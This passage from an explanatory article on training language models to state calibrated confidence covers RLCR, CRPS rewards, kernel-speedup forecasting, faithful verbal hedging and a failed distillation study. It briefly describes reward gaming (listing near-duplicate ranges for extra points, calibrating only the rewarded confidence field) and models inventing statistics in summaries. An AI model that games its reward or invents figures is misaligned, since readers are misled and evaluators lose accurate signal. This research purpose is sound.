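| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

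RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on. On other questions, the error was half that under the ordinary reward, but still large at 21 percentage points.

The calibration error of 0.03 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that was right 62% of the time and said "62%" after every answer would have an error of about zero. Its Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, and RLCR's was 0.21, so the trained model's confidence varied usefully between questions, but only somewhat. When Damani and colleagues compared a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time.

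### Why surplus digits escape the penalty

RLCR's reward depends only on whether the answer is correct and on the confidence stated with it. If the grader accepts answers within a tolerance, the reward doesn't penalize digits that the evidence doesn't support. If the grader requires an exact match, as it did on HotpotQA, the model has to give the full figure, such as 27.314%, and state low confidence in it. The model learns to report its uncertainty this way instead of writing "about a quarter".

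A grader could also accept ranges, but that creates a different problem. The table uses the earlier example of the doctor with 3 recoveries in 11 patients, and its figures are for a model that always states its confidence honestly. The last column multiplies the whole reward by the informativeness score for percentages from the discussion of coarser answers. That score runs from 0 for "0% to 100%" to 1 for an answer as precise as a tenth of a percentage point.

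| Answer | Chance of being right | Average reward | Average reward × informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.3% | about 0.3% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 27% | about 3% | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| 30%, to the nearest ten | about 30% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10% to 57% | about 95% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0% to 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The plain reward is highest for a useless answer, one that is correct and given with full confidence but provides the doctor with no information. Multiplying the reward by informativeness makes "10% to 57%" the best of the five answers. This is only a sketch, and the details matter. If the developer reduced only the points for a correct answer and left the confidence penalty alone, a model that was 40% sure of a year (informativeness 0.54) would have an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.54 − 0.24 = −0.02, and an absurd answer with zero confidence would again score better.

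### Several answers with probabilities

When a model gives a single answer with a confidence of 0.3, the reader can't tell how the other 0.7 is divided among the alternatives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply, each with a probability. In one medical example, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three probabilities.

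They compared this with sampling three separate replies from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the set of three contained the right answer 27% of the time, versus 22% for the separate replies, and used about a third as many tokens. On medical diagnosis, the average number of correct diagnoses per set rose from 0.65 to 0.77, but the first answer on the list was right only 43% of the time, down from 55%.

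The method suits questions with distinct answers, such as diagnoses, but it has two weaknesses for quantities. It treats 28% and 80% as equally wrong when the answer is 27%. And if the grader accepted ranges, a model could list "20% to 40%", "21% to 41%" and "22% to 42%" and collect three points for nearly the same answer. The training rewards distinct answers, but these ranges would count as distinct unless the grader also checked for overlap.

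### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) solves the first problem because it takes distance into account. It compares cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that the quantity is at or below each level. For $B$ ordered ranges, or bins, let $F_k$ be the total probability that the forecast gives to the first $k$ bins, and let $O_k$ be 1 if the true value lies in one of those bins and 0 otherwise. Then

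$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{k=1}^{B-1}(F_k - O_k)^2$$

Lower is better. Take three bins for a recovery rate: below 20%, 20% to 40%, and above 40%. The true rate turns out to be 15%, so $O_1$ and $O_2$ are both 1. A forecast of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the three bins has cumulative probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and its score is

$$\frac{(0.2-1)^2 + (0.9-1)^2}{2} = \frac{0.64 + 0.01}{2} = 0.325$$

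Swapping the last two probabilities puts most of the probability in the far bin and raises the score to 0.565. The Brier score for several bins, half the sum of the squared errors in the individual probabilities, is 0.57 for both forecasts.

This rule penalizes both very wide forecasts and false certainty. Suppose a forecaster's real beliefs assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three bins. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected score of 0.15, where lower is better, compared with 0.20 for claiming that the rate is certainly below 20% and 0.24 for spreading the probability evenly over the bins.

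The score also works without bins. A single number's score is then its distance from the truth, so lower is better, and a forecast with some spread can do better than a single number. If a model assigns equal probability to every rate from 25% to 35%, reporting that distribution gives an expected score of about 1.7 percentage points. The best single number, 30%, gives 2.5, and an even spread from 0% to 100% gives about 12. Leaving out the uncertainty therefore worsens the model's expected score, but writing "30.04%" instead of "30%" hardly changes it, because the two are nearly the same distance from the truth.

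### Forecasting the speed of programs

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of score as training rewards in *GPU Forecasters*. They asked models to predict how much faster a new version of a GPU kernel would run than a reference version. A kernel is a small program that does calculations on a graphics chip. Measuring each candidate takes time on expensive hardware, so a good forecast would let a search for faster kernels skip the unpromising ones.

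The researchers judged that a model reading source code can't reliably tell a twofold speedup from a threefold one, so they asked for a probability for each of eight bins on a logarithmic scale instead of a figure like "2.37 times faster". This keeps surplus digits out of the speedup forecast, but it works only where a developer can choose sensible bins in advance.

Researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, with three rewards and tested it on 480 kernels. The second column shows how close a search would get to the fastest kernel if it measured only the model's top-ranked candidates. The last column shows how far the bin to which the model gave the highest probability was from the measured speedup.

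| Reward | Share of best speedup found | Calibration error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Right bin only | −1.3 points | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Right bin and CRPS | −1.1 points | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Right bin and Brier | +2.1 points | −0.106 | +0.130 |

Khan and colleagues expected CRPS to do better because it gives credit for near misses, but the Brier reward did better on both the search and calibration. They don't explain why. The gain in the search is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the untrained model (3.9 points), so it could be chance. The improvement in calibration is clearer, since the untrained model's calibration error varied by only about 0.01 between runs, but an error of about 0.34 remained.

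All three rewards made the forecast error worse than the untrained model's. This measure uses only the most likely bin, and a model can describe its uncertainty better while its best guess gets worse. The training examples also included only kernels that ran correctly, so the model had no practice in allowing for kernels that fail.

### Spread that the reader never sees

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, used CRPS in a different way. Their model gives one number at a time, and the researchers treat several replies to the same question as a distribution. For replies $p_1, \ldots, p_K$ and a true value $y$, the reward for the group is

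$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k |p_k - y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_k\sum_l |p_k - p_l|$$

The first part rewards replies for being close to the truth, and the second stops them from all crowding onto one value. Each reply then earns the difference between the group's reward with it and without it. In the paper's example the true value is 5 and the replies are 3, 4 and 8:

| Reply | Reward from squared error | Reward from its contribution to the group |
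|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 |

Squared error penalizes the 8 most. The group reward gives the 8 as much credit as the 4, because without the 8 every reply would be too low.

Park and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on five datasets, where the model predicts properties of molecules or the running time and memory use of programs. They built 90% intervals from the spread of the replies and rescaled them after training, using a method similar to conformal adjustment. With the new reward, coverage differed from 90% by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 42 after training on squared error. The squared-error intervals must have been far too narrow, since coverage can't exceed 90% by more than 10 points. The new reward also made the predictions slightly more accurate.

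A user would see none of this uncertainty. Park and colleagues average 32 replies into one number for the final answer. The average of 32 whole numbers can have five decimal places, so a method that measures uncertainty well can still produce a final figure with more false precision than any of the replies. A user who asks only once gets a single draw from the distribution, which might be the 8. If the distribution is accurate, one draw has twice the expected squared error of the average.

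The software could easily fix this by printing the range that contains the middle 90% of the 32 replies it already has, after the same rescaling. But the reward doesn't determine what the software displays.

### Training the wording

Researchers have trained models to express doubt in words since at least 2022, when OpenAI's *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* trained GPT-3 to add phrases like "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers. Those confidence levels were well calibrated on familiar kinds of question and moderately well calibrated on others.

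Newer work often aims instead for faithfulness, which means that a model's wording matches how consistently it gives an answer, whether or not the answer is true. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often the others agreed with a given one. They then rewrote that answer with a matching phrase, such as "likely" for agreement of 55% to 70% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. OLMo2 13B's faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means that wording and agreement are unrelated and 1 means that they match perfectly. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points, depending on the questions and on where the phrase was placed.

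The resulting sentences can be strange. Asked who directed a film, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us," giving its best guess while saying that the guess was probably wrong. It described about 54% of its answers on the main test as "impossible" or "almost impossible". Only about 22% of the answers were right, so the doubt was justified, but "I don't know" would have been easier to understand.

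In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to follow each sentence with a confidence score that matches the agreement between samples. A second model then turned the scores into ordinary phrases, so a developer can change the style without repeating the training.

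Their main addition is a bonus for self-knowledge. After each reply, the model also predicts what share of its own scores are faithful. If the true share is $F$ and the prediction is $\hat F$, a reply that is already more faithful than average has that part of its reward multiplied by

$$1 + \left[1 - (\hat F - F)^2\right]$$

A model that predicts 75% when three of its four scores are faithful gets the full factor of 2. If it predicts 25%, the factor is 1.75. The bonus therefore varies only slightly, yet it made a large difference for one of the models. The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness scale revises the one Eikema and colleagues used, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

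| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the bonus | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the bonus | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, with a special prompt | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a special prompt | 0.70 | 78% |

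The small models were more faithful than the large ones but got far more questions wrong, which is possible because faithfulness doesn't measure correctness. A model that always gives the same false answer, as Gemma did with Harold Urey's birth year, can call it "certain" and still be perfectly faithful. Liu and colleagues guard against this by also rewarding correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy. Eikema and colleagues deliberately leave correctness to earlier training, and they acknowledge that their models can still be confidently wrong.

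Well-placed hedges change what people accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added hedges to all of a model's wrong contributions and to none of its correct ones. Participants' acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedges were attached to correct contributions. Acceptance of those contributions fell from 87% to 49%, so the harm from a misplaced hedge can be about as large as the benefit of a well-placed one.

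### A training run that failed

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an attempt that went wrong and explains why. Cacioli registered his plan publicly before running the experiment, so he couldn't quietly change the method after seeing the results. The model, Gemma 3 4B, stated near-maximum confidence on almost 98% of trivia questions and got 57% of them right.

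Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and turned the number of correct ones into a target confidence, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten. He didn't want to train the model on false answers, so he kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. But the model usually got a question right all ten times or not at all, so nearly every remaining example had a target of 95%, and the model learned to say "95%" regardless of the question. Its confidence had been only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (55%, where chance is 50%), and after training this fell to 51%. Accuracy also fell, by 7.6 points.

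He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which wasn't part of the plan. The figure rose to 77%, while a version trained on shuffled targets stayed at 50%, so the model had learned something about which questions it could answer. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points.

The new confidence figures are themselves falsely precise. The model gave either "5%" or "95%" in 992 of 1,000 cases. Answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers marked 5% were right 22% of the time. "Probably right" and "probably wrong" would have given the reader the same information without the misleading numbers. The study covers one small model, and its successful half still needs replication, but it's probably true more widely that a model can't learn when to express uncertainty from training examples that all express certainty.

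### From benchmark questions to ordinary prose

All these methods train on questions with a checkable answer, and their benefits shrink on questions unlike those used in training. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets. In Cacioli's second attempt, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones dropped from 77% on trivia to 62% on a multiple-choice exam. Liu and colleagues report the best transfer. Both models in the table scored above 0.8 for faithfulness on all ten datasets, including mathematics problems with long solutions.

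Ordinary prose is even further from these training tasks. People don't usually ask for a confidence score when they request a summary, and a developer has to decide whether to show one after every sentence. A single score for a sentence also can't show which of its numbers are reliable. In "The trial of 8,313 patients found a 27.3% improvement over six years", the model may have copied the first number from the source, invented the second and guessed the third.

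Training could also change only the format it rewards. A model might learn to write calibrated numbers in the confidence field but keep writing "27.3%" in its paragraphs, because the reward never depended on those digits. The studies above measured confidence, coverage and wording, so they can't rule this out. A direct test would ask a model, before and after such training, to summarize a study that contains no statistics, the kind of request Claude mishandled in Illingworth's example. Researchers could then count the invented figures and, in figures with some basis, the digits that the source doesn't support.
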